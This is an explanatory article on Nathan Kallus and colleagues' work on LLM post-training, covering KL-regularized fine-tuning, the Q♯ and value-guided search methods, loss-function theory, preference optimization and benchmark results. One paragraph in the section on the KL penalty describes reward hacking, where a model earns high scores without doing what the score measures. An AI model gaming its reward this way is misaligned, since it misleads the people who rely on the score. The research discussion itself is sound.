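# Nathan Kallus's work on LLM post-training: Q♯ and value-guided search

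## KL-regularized fine-tuning and the research behind the two papers

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one and adds it to the text. The model acquires these probabilities in pre-training, by learning to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training is whatever developers do afterwards to make the answers more useful or more often right. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and the scores influence later answers. Usually this means changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Two 2025 papers instead propose leaving the weights alone and training a second, usually smaller model to steer the first one while it writes.

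Nathan Kallus, a co-author of both papers, is an associate professor at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's New York City campus, and a research director at Netflix. His research interests include causal inference, sequential decision-making and algorithmic fairness, according to Stanford Data Science's *Nathan Kallus*.

In *Q♯* (read "Q sharp"), which appeared in February 2025, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) steer the model token by token and prove that their method approaches the best possible policy under a certain objective. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, which followed in May, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) steer it in blocks of thousands of tokens, for the long written-out reasoning that recent models produce on hard mathematics. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted both for its 2025 main track. Jin Peng Zhou and Kaiwen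 Wang are among the equal first authors on both papers. Jonathan Chang, Zhaolin Gao, Kianté Brantley and Wen Sun also worked on both, and Kilian Weinberger worked on *Q♯*.

### Writing text as a decision process

Reinforcement learning theory describes a task by its states, the actions available in each state, a transition rule for what happens after each action, and rewards. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The transition rule appends that token to the text. This step is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from how the model samples tokens. A policy assigns probabilities to the actions in each state, so a language model is a policy.

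Determinism lets a researcher return to any partial answer and have the model finish it again, as many times as computing resources allow. This isn't possible with a robot that has already fallen over. Two other features make the problem hard. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of only ten tokens, so no table of states is possible and any prediction has to generalize from a tiny sample. The reward also usually comes only at the end. On a mathematics problem, the model may make thousands of choices and receive a single number, which is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise.

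### The objective and its penalty

Maximizing the expected reward alone would let the model drift anywhere. Both papers work from an objective with a penalty for drifting. Let π_ref be the reference model, the language model as it stands before reinforcement learning, and let π be the policy that is to replace it. The KL-regularized objective is

J(π) = E_π[ r(x, y) ] − η · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y the finished answer and r the reward. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Here it equals the average, over answers that π writes, of the sum over tokens of ln(π / π_ref), the logarithm of how much more probable each token is under the new policy than under the old one. The weight η (eta) sets the price of departing: a smaller η allows larger departures.

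Suppose, as a toy example, that the reward depends on a single token, which the reference model picks 1% of the time. Picking it leads to a correct answer, worth 1, and any other choice earns 0. A policy that always picks the token incurs a KL penalty of η · ln 100, or about 4.6η. At η = 0.1 the penalty is 0.46, well below the reward for a correct answer, and the best policy picks the token more than 99% of the time. At η = 0.3 the penalty is 1.38, which exceeds the reward, and the best policy picks the token only about 22% of the time.

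Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty, reward hacking and catastrophic forgetting. Reward hacking happens when a model finds answers that score well without doing what the score was supposed to measure. This is a constant risk when the score comes from another model that imitates human ratings. It is less of a concern for mathematics with a known final answer, because a program can check the answer by comparing two numbers, though a model can still reach the right number by bad reasoning. Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities from earlier training while the model learns something new, is a concern with either kind of scoring.

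### Changing the weights, or guiding the choices

Policy-based methods pursue this objective by changing the model's weights. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, samples answers from the current model and adjusts the weights so that well-rewarded answers become more probable. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits the size of each adjustment and trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from a partial answer, so that the adjustment depends on whether an answer did better than expected. Wang and colleagues ran PPO on a DeepSeek model of 1.5 billion parameters to test whether their search would still help a model already trained with PPO. They used eight H100 GPUs and 2,250 steps, with a KL weight of 0.0001. This penalty is very light, since an answer would need a summed log-ratio of 10,000 before the penalty cancelled a reward of 1, compared with 10 at the η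 of 0.1 used in most of the Q♯ experiments.

DPO, or direct preference optimization, also changes the weights but is not a policy-gradient method. It needs no fresh samples and no separate reward model, only pairs of answers with a record of which one people preferred. It assumes that the probability of preferring one answer is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference in reward between the two, which is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Under the KL-regularized objective, the best policy's log-ratio to the reference model reveals the reward up to a constant that is the same for both answers. Training then reduces to something like classification. For each pair DPO minimizes

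−ln σ( η · [ ln π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁) − ln π(y₀)/π_ref(y₀) ] ),

where y₁ is the preferred answer, y₀ the other one and σ the logistic function.

Value-based guidance leaves the reference model's weights unchanged. It uses a value model to predict, from a partial answer, the reward that the finished answer will get. PPO's critic makes the same kind of prediction but is used only during training, whereas guidance uses the value model during generation. At each step, the procedure starts from the reference model's probabilities and shifts them towards the continuations that the value model rates higher. Q♯ differs from an earlier guidance method, controlled decoding, in how much it shifts the probabilities and in what its value model predicts.

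Retraining takes a lot of compute once, but the model then needs no more compute to run than before. Guidance adds computation to every answer, but a small value model can steer a much larger model that would take a lot of compute to retrain. Zhou and colleagues also make the stronger claim that policy-based methods "can fall short of fixing shortcuts inherited from pre-training", though their direct evidence for it comes from a synthetic graph puzzle rather than ordinary language.

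Both papers measure accuracy in two main ways, which can give quite different results. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a single sampled answer gets right. Majority voting samples several answers to the same problem and returns the most common one. Suppose eight samples give the answer 12 three times, 15 twice and three other numbers once each. If 12 is correct, the vote succeeds, although a single sample had only about a three-in-eight chance of being right. If 15 is correct, the vote fails, although a quarter of the samples were right. Weighted voting adds up the value model's scores for each answer instead of counting votes equally. If each 12 scores 0.2 and each 15 scores 0.7, the totals are 0.6 and 1.4, and 15 wins. Voting requires a way to tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but hard for proofs. It also requires eight generations per problem in this example,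 compared with one for pass@1, so the two scores reflect different amounts of compute.

### Why the choice of loss matters

Value-based guidance depends on accurate predictions of reward, and Wang, Kallus and Sun had already studied how to learn them. The standard method minimizes the squared error between predicted and observed reward. Distributional reinforcement learning instead predicts the whole distribution of possible rewards. It had worked well in practice, including in game playing and in steering stratospheric balloons, but it was unclear why, since the algorithms use only the mean of the distribution to choose an action.

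Wang, Kevin Zhou and colleagues (2023) offered the first mathematical explanation in *The Benefits of Being Distributional*. They work with costs between 0 and 1 instead of rewards and bound the regret, the total extra cost that a learner incurs over K attempts compared with the best policy. Their bound grows like √(K·V\*) + log K, where V\* is the expected cost of the best policy, whereas ordinary bounds grow like √K. When V\* is close to zero, the first term nearly disappears, leaving mainly the logarithm. Bounds of this type, called small-loss bounds, match the ordinary ones in the worst case and are better when the best policy has almost no cost.

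A simpler setting shows the reason most easily, and *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2024) opens its survey of the subject with it. A learner sees n examples, each with the cost of every available action, fits a function that predicts cost, and then picks the action with the lowest prediction. With squared error, the analysis bounds the excess cost of these choices using the average squared gap between predicted and true cost, and the excess cost shrinks like 1/√n. Using the squared gap makes the bound loose, because a cost between 0 and 1 whose mean is near 0 cannot vary much, which makes its mean easier to estimate, and fitting with squared error does not exploit this.

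Training with binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no classification, gives an excess cost of order √(V\*/n) + 1/n. Cross-entropy is more sensitive than squared error to mistakes near 0 and 1. Predicting 0.55 when the true value is 0.5 gives the same squared error as predicting 0.06 when the true value is 0.01, but the second mistake increases cross-entropy between six and seven times as much. The proof replaces the squared gap with the Hellinger distance, a measure of difference between distributions that is also more sensitive near 0 and 1. The result is due to Dylan Foster and Akshay Krishnamurthy, according to the survey.

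That leaves the question of what learning the full distribution adds, because cross-entropy needs only the mean. The 2023 paper did not settle it: its bound for one-step problems depends on the number of actions and the best achievable cost in the same way as that of an existing algorithm, FastCB, which uses cross-entropy. The new algorithm did beat FastCB on three real-world tasks, so the experiments ran somewhat ahead of the theory. Wang, Oertell and colleagues (2024), in *More Benefits of Being Distributional*, closed the gap with bounds that scale with the variance of the returns. These also shrink fast when costs are high but predictable, a case in which cross-entropy has no such guarantee. The survey's comparison of the three losses looks like this:

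| Loss used to fit the predictions | Worst case | Best policy's cost is small | Costs vary little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Binary cross-entropy | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/√n |
| Maximum likelihood over the whole distribution | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/n |

Ignoring constants, reaching an excess cost of 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples at the slower rate and 100 at the faster one. But the constants are large (232 and 2,300 in the 2023 bound for one-step problems), so these results show how the need for data scales but can't predict how much data a given project will save. The last row also requires the family of functions that the learner searches to contain the true distribution of costs, while the other two rows require only the true mean.

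When the reward is either 0 or 1, as it is for mathematics problems, the reward's distribution has a single parameter, the probability of success. Predicting the distribution is therefore the same task as predicting the mean, and maximum likelihood becomes cross-entropy. Zhou and colleagues use this equivalence in their analysis of Q♯. The value model for block-wise search is also a classifier, with a third class for answers that reach the length limit before they finish.

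Later work supports the same conclusion. In *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, Alex Ayoub, Csaba Szepesvári and colleagues (2025) prove that average absolute error is a better target than average squared error for keeping a learned policy close to the best one, and that cross-entropy losses fit this target better than squared loss does. Their experiments use linear models, which are much simpler than language models. The support is also not fully independent, because Ayoub and Szepesvári wrote a 2024 paper on the same question with Wang and Kallus.

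### Preferences without a known link

In a solo paper from December 2025, Kallus returned to the logistic assumption behind DPO. If people's preferences do not follow the logistic curve, the rewards that DPO infers are biased, and the error carries over to the trained model. Kallus still aims to maximize reward within a limit on divergence from the reference model, but he treats the link, the function that turns a reward difference into a probability of preference, as unknown. His main assumption is that the family of policies under training contains the best one within that limit. The probability that people prefer one answer to another then depends only on a single number for the pair, which for KL divergence is the difference of log-ratios in DPO's loss. This number needs to be learned only up to scale, because the divergence limit fixes the scale. Kallus proposes three ways to learn it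 under the name semiparametric preference optimization. The first fits the best increasing curve for each candidate policy, the second estimates the link by smoothing the observed preferences, and the third avoids estimating the link by ranking pairs of answers against other pairs. He proves convergence rates for the second and third. In simulations with 1,000 preference pairs, every method did well when the link was logistic. DPO deteriorated as the link departed from logistic, while the smoothing method did best throughout. A small test on Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, gave similar results over four runs, although there the ranking method was the steadiest of the three. Kallus generated the preferences in both experiments from known rewards, so the results do not show how far human raters depart from the logistic curve.

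## How Q♯ computes and learns its guidance

Q♯ guides the reference model by scoring each candidate token with the soft Q-function, Q\*(x, y), which is the best KL-regularized return obtainable after adding token y to the partial answer x. This definition depends on the best policy, which the algorithm has to find, but for text generation a short calculation gives Q\* in terms of the reference model alone.

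### From the objective to an identity

Suppose that Q\*(x, y) were available for every candidate token y. The best next-token probabilities π would then maximize

Σ π(y) · Q\*(x, y) − η · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Let Z(x) be the average of exp(Q\*(x, y)/η) over tokens drawn from the reference model, and let

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(Q\*(x, y)/η) / Z(x).

Rearranging the objective in terms of π\* gives η · ln Z(x) − η · KL(π ‖ π\*). A KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the best choice is π = π\*. The best return from the partial answer x is therefore V\*(x) = η · ln Z(x).

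The next step depends on determinism. Adding y to x always produces the same longer text, xy, so Q\*(x, y) is simply V\*(xy). It follows that exp(V\*(x)/η) is the average of exp(V\*(xy)/η) over the reference model's choice of y. The same equation holds for xy, for the text one token longer, and so on until the answer ends and its value is the reward r. All these nested averages collapse into a single average over the reference model's completions:

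Q\*(x, y) = η · ln E_ref[ exp(r/η) | x, y ].

This would fail if the transitions were random, because Q\* would be an average of V\* over the possible next states, and the exponential of an average is not the average of the exponentials.

When two tokens have the same expected reward, the formula favors the one with a better chance of a high reward. Suppose the reference model always earns 0.5 after one token, and earns 0 or 1 with equal probability after another. Both have an expected reward of 0.5, but at η = 0.1 the soft Q-function is 0.5 for the safe token and 0.93 for the risky one. The risky token scores higher because a good policy can pick out the completions worth 1, with a penalty of only 0.1 · ln 2, or about 0.07. This preference weakens as the penalty weight η grows. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) applies the same formula to a handful of sampled answers and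 notes that a very small penalty weight gives the best reward in the sample, while a very large one gives the average.

Zhou and colleagues credit this identity to earlier papers, including one from 2018. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues had already written the soft value for language models in this form. Q♯'s contribution is the algorithm for learning the reward distribution from samples, and the algorithm's guarantee.

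The identity by itself does not favour guidance over retraining, since it can also be used to change a model's weights. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), three of whom (Brantley, Gao and Sun) also worked on Q♯, do this in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*. They estimate V\* for each training problem from eight answers by the reference model. Then they adjust the weights by least squares so that, for each answer, η times the log-ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model matches its reward minus V\*.

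### Right-or-wrong rewards

On a mathematics problem the reward is 1 or 0. Let p be the chance that the reference model, continuing after token y, reaches the correct answer. The average of exp(r/η) is then p · exp(1/η) + (1 − p), so Q♯ multiplies the token's probability by 1 + p(exp(1/η) − 1) before normalizing. Controlled decoding multiplies it by exp(p/η). At η = 0.1 the weights are very different:

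| Chance of success, p | Weight under Q♯ | Weight under controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 221 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 6,609 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 19,824 | 8,103 |

Q♯ strongly favors a token with a slim chance of leading to a correct answer over one with almost none, but it separates tokens with chances of 0.3 and 0.9 under the reference model much less sharply. Its weights for those two tokens differ by a factor of 3, compared with about 400 under controlled decoding. If the reference model gives the two tokens equal probability, Q♯ picks the better one 75% of the time, at a KL of 0.13, while controlled decoding picks it 99.8% of the time, at a KL of 0.68. Q♯'s weaker preference is right for this objective because guidance continues after the token, so a well-guided policy will almost certainly reach the correct answer even from the token with a 0.3 chance.

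The difference between Q♯ and controlled decoding can accumulate over a whole answer. Under Q♯, the normalizer Z at each step equals the previous token's weight, so multiplying the steps together cancels everything except the ratio exp(r/η) / E_ref[exp(r/η)] for the complete answer. A correct answer therefore becomes at most 1/p₀ times as probable as before, where p₀ is the reference model's chance of solving the problem from the start, and the KL is at most ln(1/p₀) however long the answer is. If the reference model solves a problem half the time, this KL bound is 0.69. Controlled decoding's weights do not cancel this way, so its KL can grow with every token at which the candidates' chances differ. This helps explain the large KL that Zhou and colleagues measured for it.

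At η = 0.1, the Q♯ weight is almost exactly proportional to p, unless p is close to 1/22,000 or lower. By Bayes' rule, weighting tokens by p gives the reference model's distribution restricted to correct answers. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the reward in this regime as a soft constraint on the reference model. Because its weights are nearly proportional to p, Q♯ for mathematics at a small η comes close to FUDGE, a 2021 method by Kevin Yang and Dan Klein that weights tokens by a classifier's prediction of success.

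With exact values and η = 0.1, Q♯ would correctly answer 96% of the time on a problem that the reference model solves once in a thousand attempts. A problem that the reference model never solves would stay unsolved, since every token would have weight 1. Real gains are much smaller, so the hard part is learning p.

### What controlled decoding optimizes instead

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, prove that their weights are optimal for a different objective. At each step, they maximize the expected reward if the reference model wrote everything after the next token, minus a penalty for departing from the reference model on that token. They note that this is more restrictive than an objective for the whole answer. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, arrived at the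 same weights independently and present them as the solution to the whole-answer problem. But their derivation treats each step separately, so it leaves out how a token changes the partial answers that the policy will continue later.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the effect of this omission with a tree of two successive choices. The reference model first goes left or right. Going left always earns 0.1. Going right leads to a second choice, where the reference model picks an option worth 1 with probability 0.05 and an option worth 0 otherwise. Going right therefore earns 0.05 on average under the reference model, so controlled decoding favours going left. As η approaches zero, controlled decoding always goes left, while Q♯ goes right and earns 1.

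At η = 0.1, with both branches equally likely, controlled decoding goes left 62% of the time and Q♯ goes right 99.8% of the time. Once on the right branch, both almost always take the option worth 1. The totals are:

| Policy | Expected reward | KL from reference model | Reward − 0.1 · KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.075 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.44 | 1.16 | 0.32 |
| Q♯ | 0.997 | 3.65 | 0.63 |

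Q♯ does clearly better on the objective, but its KL is higher here. Optimality at a given η guarantees only the best combination of reward and KL. It is fairer to compare the methods at the same KL. With η raised to 0.259, Q♯ also has a KL of 1.16, and its reward is 0.53, compared with 0.44 for the other method.

The paper also states that, as η shrinks to zero, the KL of controlled decoding tends to ln(1/p_L) and that of Q♯ to ln(1/p_R), so controlled decoding would have the higher KL whenever p_L is smaller than p_R. But the limit for Q♯ omits the choice on the right branch, where always taking an option of probability 0.05 adds ln 20, or about 3. The correct limit is ln(20/p_R). Controlled decoding therefore ends with the higher KL only if p_L is below p_R/20, which means that the reference model goes left less than 4.8% of the time. Controlled decoding can still do worse than Q♯ on both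 reward and KL, but in a much narrower range of cases than the theorem implies.

### Learning the values

In practice the values are estimates, and small errors in them can matter a good deal. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, confirm that token-by-token guidance with exact values samples exactly from the best policy. They also construct a case with three equally likely letters, a, b and c, where the target is any string without c. The value estimates are exact except that they are too high by a fraction ε whenever the latest letter is a. The guided strings still avoid c, but they contain slightly too many a's, and the distance from the correct distribution grows like ε√H, where H is the length. An error of 1% becomes substantial at around 10,000 tokens. Their remedy lets the sampler back up by deleting tokens. Q♯ never backs up, and relies on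 accurate values for the partial answers it generates.

Its training loop has four steps:

1. Form the guided policy from the reference model and the current value model.
2. For each sample, pick a random position. Let the guided policy write the answer up to that position (the roll-in) and the reference model write the rest (the roll-out).
3. Record the reward, and store it with every partial answer from the switch onwards.
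4. Retrain the value model on all the data so far, and repeat.

The reference model has to write the roll-out because the identity averages over the reference model's completions. The reward is then a sample from the distribution that the value model must learn. For a partial answer from before the switch, the reward would not be such a sample, because the guided policy wrote part of what followed.

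The roll-in solves a different problem, which is that a value model trained only on the reference model's writing may be accurate there but poor on the partial answers that guidance leads to. Controlled decoding and value augmented sampling don't protect against this because they train on a fixed set of answers. Zhou and colleagues take their solution from DAgger, an algorithm for learning from demonstrations that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. In DAgger, the learner acts, an expert labels the situations the learner gets into, and the learner retrains on all the labeled situations collected so far. Q♯ is even closer to AggreVaTe, a 2014 successor that labels each situation with the outcome of letting the expert finish. In Q♯, the reference model serves as the expert.

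The experiments use two rounds of data collection and training. Zhou and colleagues collect 16 answers to each training question, mark them right or wrong, and drop the questions whose answers are all right or all wrong. The reference model alone generates the first round of answers. For the second round, they collect answers with the guided policy and retrain the value model from scratch on the old and new data combined. They saw no major improvement from further rounds.

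Q♯'s value model predicts how the reference model would fare, and this target stays fixed because the reference model never changes. PPO's critic predicts how the current policy will fare, so its target changes with every policy update and older samples go out of date. Han and colleagues suspect that this circular dependence between critic and policy is one reason PPO performs worse than sampling many answers and keeping the best. Their method and controlled decoding also have fixed targets, but Q♯ uses one from which the correct weights follow. Q♯ also avoids bootstrapping, the common practice of training a value model partly on its own predictions, which is often unstable in deep networks.

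For right-or-wrong rewards, the value model outputs p, and for other rewards it can predict a histogram. Neither output depends on η, so a user can change η at generation time without retraining. *PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) adapts the scheme to data that contain only preferences. Its model predicts how often a completion would be preferred to the one the reference model writes by always choosing its most likely token. This removes the separate reward model but brings back the Bradley–Terry assumption.

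### Keeping generation affordable

The value model could read the partial answer once and output a value for every token in the vocabulary. Han and colleagues tried this design and found that rare tokens, which hardly appear in the training data, receive more or less arbitrary values. They, like Zhou and colleagues, got better results from a model that reads the partial answer together with one candidate token and outputs a single number. Applied to every token, that design is far too slow, since Llama 3, the model family in the Q♯ experiments, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and each would need its own pass.

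Most of those tokens have almost no chance of coming next, so Q♯ scores only the 20 that are most likely under the reference model. In preliminary tests this worked about as well as scoring them all. The value model scores all 20 candidates in a single pass. It receives the partial answer followed by the candidates, with a mask that lets each candidate attend to the partial answer but not to the other candidates. Generating each token therefore takes one pass of the reference model and one of the much smaller value model. Han and colleagues had already restricted scoring to the most likely tokens and assigned the rest the average value of the scored ones.

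### The guarantee

Zhou and colleagues prove convergence for a slightly different version of the algorithm, which plays one uniformly random token at the switch and learns through an idealized online procedure. Let π_k be the guided policy in round k, out of K rounds, and let J be the KL-regularized objective. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Σ_k [ J(π\*) − J(π_k) ] ≲ A · V_max · ( √( β · Σ_h Σ_k CV²_{h,k} ) + β · max_h E_h ).

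The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". A is the number of possible actions, V_max is the largest possible reward, and h is the position in the answer. β is ln(1/δ) plus the amount by which the learning procedure's total prediction loss exceeds that of the true distribution. For a finite family of candidate functions, this excess is at most a constant times the logarithm of the family's size. CV is the standard deviation of exp(r/η) divided by its mean when the reference model completes partial answers that π_k reaches. E_h is the largest possible value of exp((V_max − Q\*)/η) at position h.

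The theorem assumes deterministic transitions and realizability, which means that the value model can represent the true reward distribution for every partial answer. Realizability can't be verified for a neural network, but it is a weaker assumption than comparable results require. Methods that bootstrap usually also require that the model can represent every intermediate training target.

Low variance helps because the leading term consists entirely of CV. In the worst case, the sum on the left grows like √K, so the average gap per round shrinks like 1/√K. If each partial answer nearly determines the reference model's reward, the leading term almost vanishes and the average gap shrinks like ln K / K. Earlier work on distributional reinforcement learning showed the same gain from predictable outcomes.

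For right-or-wrong rewards the bound simplifies to

Σ_k [ J(π\*) − J(π_k) ] ≲ A · ( √( β · Σ_h Σ_k E[(1 − p)/p] ) + β · max(1/p) ),

and realizability has to hold only for p itself. η has disappeared, which is a real improvement, since E_h can otherwise be as large as exp(1/η). In its place the bound needs the reference model to retain some chance of success after every token. Brantley and colleagues need a similar condition for their weight-training method, but only for the problem as a whole. Applied to every partial answer it is very demanding. Once the model has written a wrong final digit and stopped, p is zero and the simplified bound is infinite.

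The general bound stays finite in that case, but E_h is then exp(10), or about 22,000, at η = 0.1. Multiplying this by 128,000 actions makes the second term about 2.8 billion times β. The reference model is always within 1 of the best value of the objective, so, ignoring constants, the bound isn't useful until K reaches billions of rounds, and the experiments used two. The factor A appears because the proof must cover every token in the vocabulary, however unlikely. The theorem shows that the procedure converges to the right policy, which controlled decoding fails to do even with exact values, but it can't be used to predict how well two rounds of training will work.

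## How Q♯ performed, and the comparison with policy-based training

Zhou and colleagues compare Q♯ directly with policy-based methods in only one experiment, on a path-finding puzzle that Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). In their other experiments, on mathematics problems, they compare Q♯ with controlled decoding and the unguided reference model.

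### The star-graph puzzle

A star graph G(d, ℓ) has d separate paths of length ℓ leading out from a central node. The prompt lists the graph's edges in random order, then names the center and the end of one path, and the model must write out the path between them. The path is easy to find by tracing edges back from its end, because only one edge leads into each node. A model that starts from the center has a choice only at the first step, but choosing correctly requires looking all the way down the path.

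With next-token training, the model learns a shortcut instead. During training it receives the correct path so far and predicts the next node. From the second node onwards, it can look up the edge that leaves the previous node. Once it has learned this lookup, it can learn to plan only from predicting the first node. That prediction gives no partial credit, because a procedure that gets any of the backward steps wrong does no better than guessing. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models fitted their 200,000 training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they picked a first node at random and followed it to the end, which is right about 1/d of the time. Models of the same kinds learned the task when they had to write the path in reverse, so the architecture was not the obstacle.

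Zhou and colleagues asked whether post-training could repair the shortcut. They trained GPT-2 small (for two of the graph shapes) and GPT-2 medium (for the third) on 200,000 graphs until the shortcut appeared, and used another 200,000 graphs for post-training. REINFORCE sampled paths from the model and gave 1 for a correct path and −0.1 for a wrong one, because a harsher penalty made accuracy collapse to zero. DPO and its variant RPO learned from pairs, each with the correct path and a wrong path that the model had written. The value models for Q♯ and controlled decoding learned from the same pairs, with the correct paths labeled 1 and the wrong ones 0. Bobbili and colleagues give these accuracies, in percent, for the same methods and graph shapes:

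| Method | G(2,5) | G(5,5) | G(3,8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After next-token training | 49.9 | 19.8 | 33.2 |
| REINFORCE | 49.2 | 13.1 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 37.6 | 0 | 0 |
| RPO | 49.7 | 19.9 | 33.5 |
| Controlled decoding | 99.9 | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| Q♯ | 99.9 | 97.0 | 98.6 |

DPO's zeros occur because its loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two answers. Training can therefore widen the gap while making both answers less likely, until the model writes neither. RPO adds a term that keeps the preferred answer likely, which prevented the collapse but did not remove the shortcut.

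### Why guidance worked here

Controlled decoding did as well as Q♯, so the result supports value-based guidance in general, not Q♯'s formula in particular. The two formulas give nearly the same weights on this puzzle. Once the shortcut model has written a first node, it follows that path to the end, so its chance of success is close to either 0 or 1, and the weights are identical when that chance is exactly 0 or 1. The experiment also left out Q♯'s repeated data collection, since the value models learned from a fixed set of pairs.

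Zhou and colleagues suggest that policy-based training failed because shortcuts are hard for a transformer to unlearn. Guidance avoids the problem by using a separate network, trained on a different task, to make the choices. That task may also be easier to learn. If the value model trains on every partial answer, as in the standard Q♯ procedure, its examples range from easy to hard. For a complete path, it only has to check whether the last node is the goal. One node earlier, it has to look one edge ahead, and so on back to the first choice. Bachmann and Nagarajan saw a similar order when they hid the correct path during training. On the graphs where this worked, the model learned the later nodes first.

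REINFORCE also had less information to learn from than the value models. Its training data included a correct path only when its own model happened to guess one, while theirs included a correct path for every training graph. This could explain part of REINFORCE's failure, but not RPO's, because RPO learned from the same pairs as the value models. The comparison with RPO is therefore better evidence for guidance.

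### Policy gradients can solve the puzzle

Later work shows that policy-based training can succeed on this task. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on it with Dr. GRPO, a variant of the policy-gradient method GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The trained model solved graphs with five paths of five nodes, the shape on which REINFORCE had scored 13%. It could write out its reasoning before answering, while Zhou and colleagues' GPT-2 models had to produce the path immediately.

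Policy-based training failed on graphs with ten paths of ten nodes, because the model never found a correct path for training to reinforce. Three methods meant to help with rare rewards also failed. One of them, VinePPO, estimates the value of each partial answer by having the model complete it several times, but every estimate is zero if every completion fails. Q♯ could not overcome the lack of correct paths either.

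Adding easier data worked. When five-by-five graphs made up half the training set, the same algorithm trained the model to solve the ten-by-ten ones. But easier graphs helped only if the model learned the right approach from them. From graphs with only two paths, it learned to try two branches and stop, and from graphs with paths of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the edge list. Mixing all four shapes worked, so a developer doesn't need to know in advance which examples will help.

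*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer on a related graph task that requires written-out steps. With rewards only for the final answer, policy gradient trains the transformer to walk through the graph node by node if the training data contain enough simple examples. As the share of simple examples goes to zero, learning becomes infeasible.

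Three policy-based methods failed on the puzzle where value models succeeded, but the tests used small models that had already learned the shortcut and had to answer without reasoning. The result therefore doesn't establish that policy-based methods cannot repair shortcuts. Better pre-training can also prevent the shortcut. Zhou and colleagues note that a model trained to predict backwards as well as forwards solves the puzzle without any post-training.

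### Results on mathematics problems

Zhou and colleagues used two standard collections, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (high-school competition problems). The reference models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the value model had 1 billion. Each cell gives pass@1 in percent, with the KL divergence from the reference model in brackets:

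| Reference model and test | Alone | Controlled decoding | Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 (6.39) | 78.4 (2.65) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 (7.43) | 85.1 (3.67) |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 (15.27) | 27.1 (7.14) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 (26.8) | 46.7 (8.69) |

The GSM8K test has 1,319 problems and the MATH test 500, so the standard error of each accuracy is about 1 point on GSM8K and 2 on MATH. Q♯ leads controlled decoding by 0.6 to 2.2 points, too small a gap for any single row to establish. It leads in all four rows, with and without majority voting, which is some evidence of a small but real advantage. The difference in KL is much clearer, since Q♯'s KL is less than half of controlled decoding's in every row. When η was varied on GSM8K, Q♯ also had higher accuracy at a given KL, while controlled decoding at small η drifted so far from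 the unguided model that its accuracy fell below that model's.

The 1-billion-parameter value model could also guide a model 70 times its size. It raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter value model raised it to 64.1%. With Llama 3 70B, the gains were only 0.8 and 1.1 points, and majority-voting accuracy fell very slightly.

To see which design choices mattered, Zhou and colleagues changed them one at a time, measuring pass@1 on questions held out from the training sets:

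| Version of Q♯ | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Standard design, one round | 82.3 | 67.4 |
| Trains on one partial answer per sample | 80.5 | 64.5 |
| Scores the whole vocabulary at once | 81.4 | 66.4 |
| Squared-error loss | 81.4 | 65.4 |
| Standard design, two rounds | 83.5 | 68.5 |

Training on every partial answer after the switch to the reference model helped most. Cross-entropy beat squared error, as the theory of loss functions predicts, by 0.9 and 2 points, and the second round of data collection added about 1 point. These differences are small given that each version was run only once. The scores are far above the test results (68.5% against 46.7% on MATH), so the held-out questions were probably easier for the models or more familiar to them.

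All these gains rely on a program that checks the final answer. When Bobbili and colleagues replaced it with a reward model learned from preference pairs, Q♯ scored 67.2% on GSM8K, below the unguided model's 69.1%.

The mathematics tables show that Q♯ improves on an earlier guidance method. None of them includes PPO, REINFORCE or DPO, so they don't test whether guidance beats retraining on mathematics.

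### How much the value estimates lose

With exact values and η = 0.1, Q♯ would raise even a 5% chance of success to more than 99%, but it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on MATH only from 43.9% to 46.7%. Most of the theoretical gain is therefore lost because the values have to be estimated.

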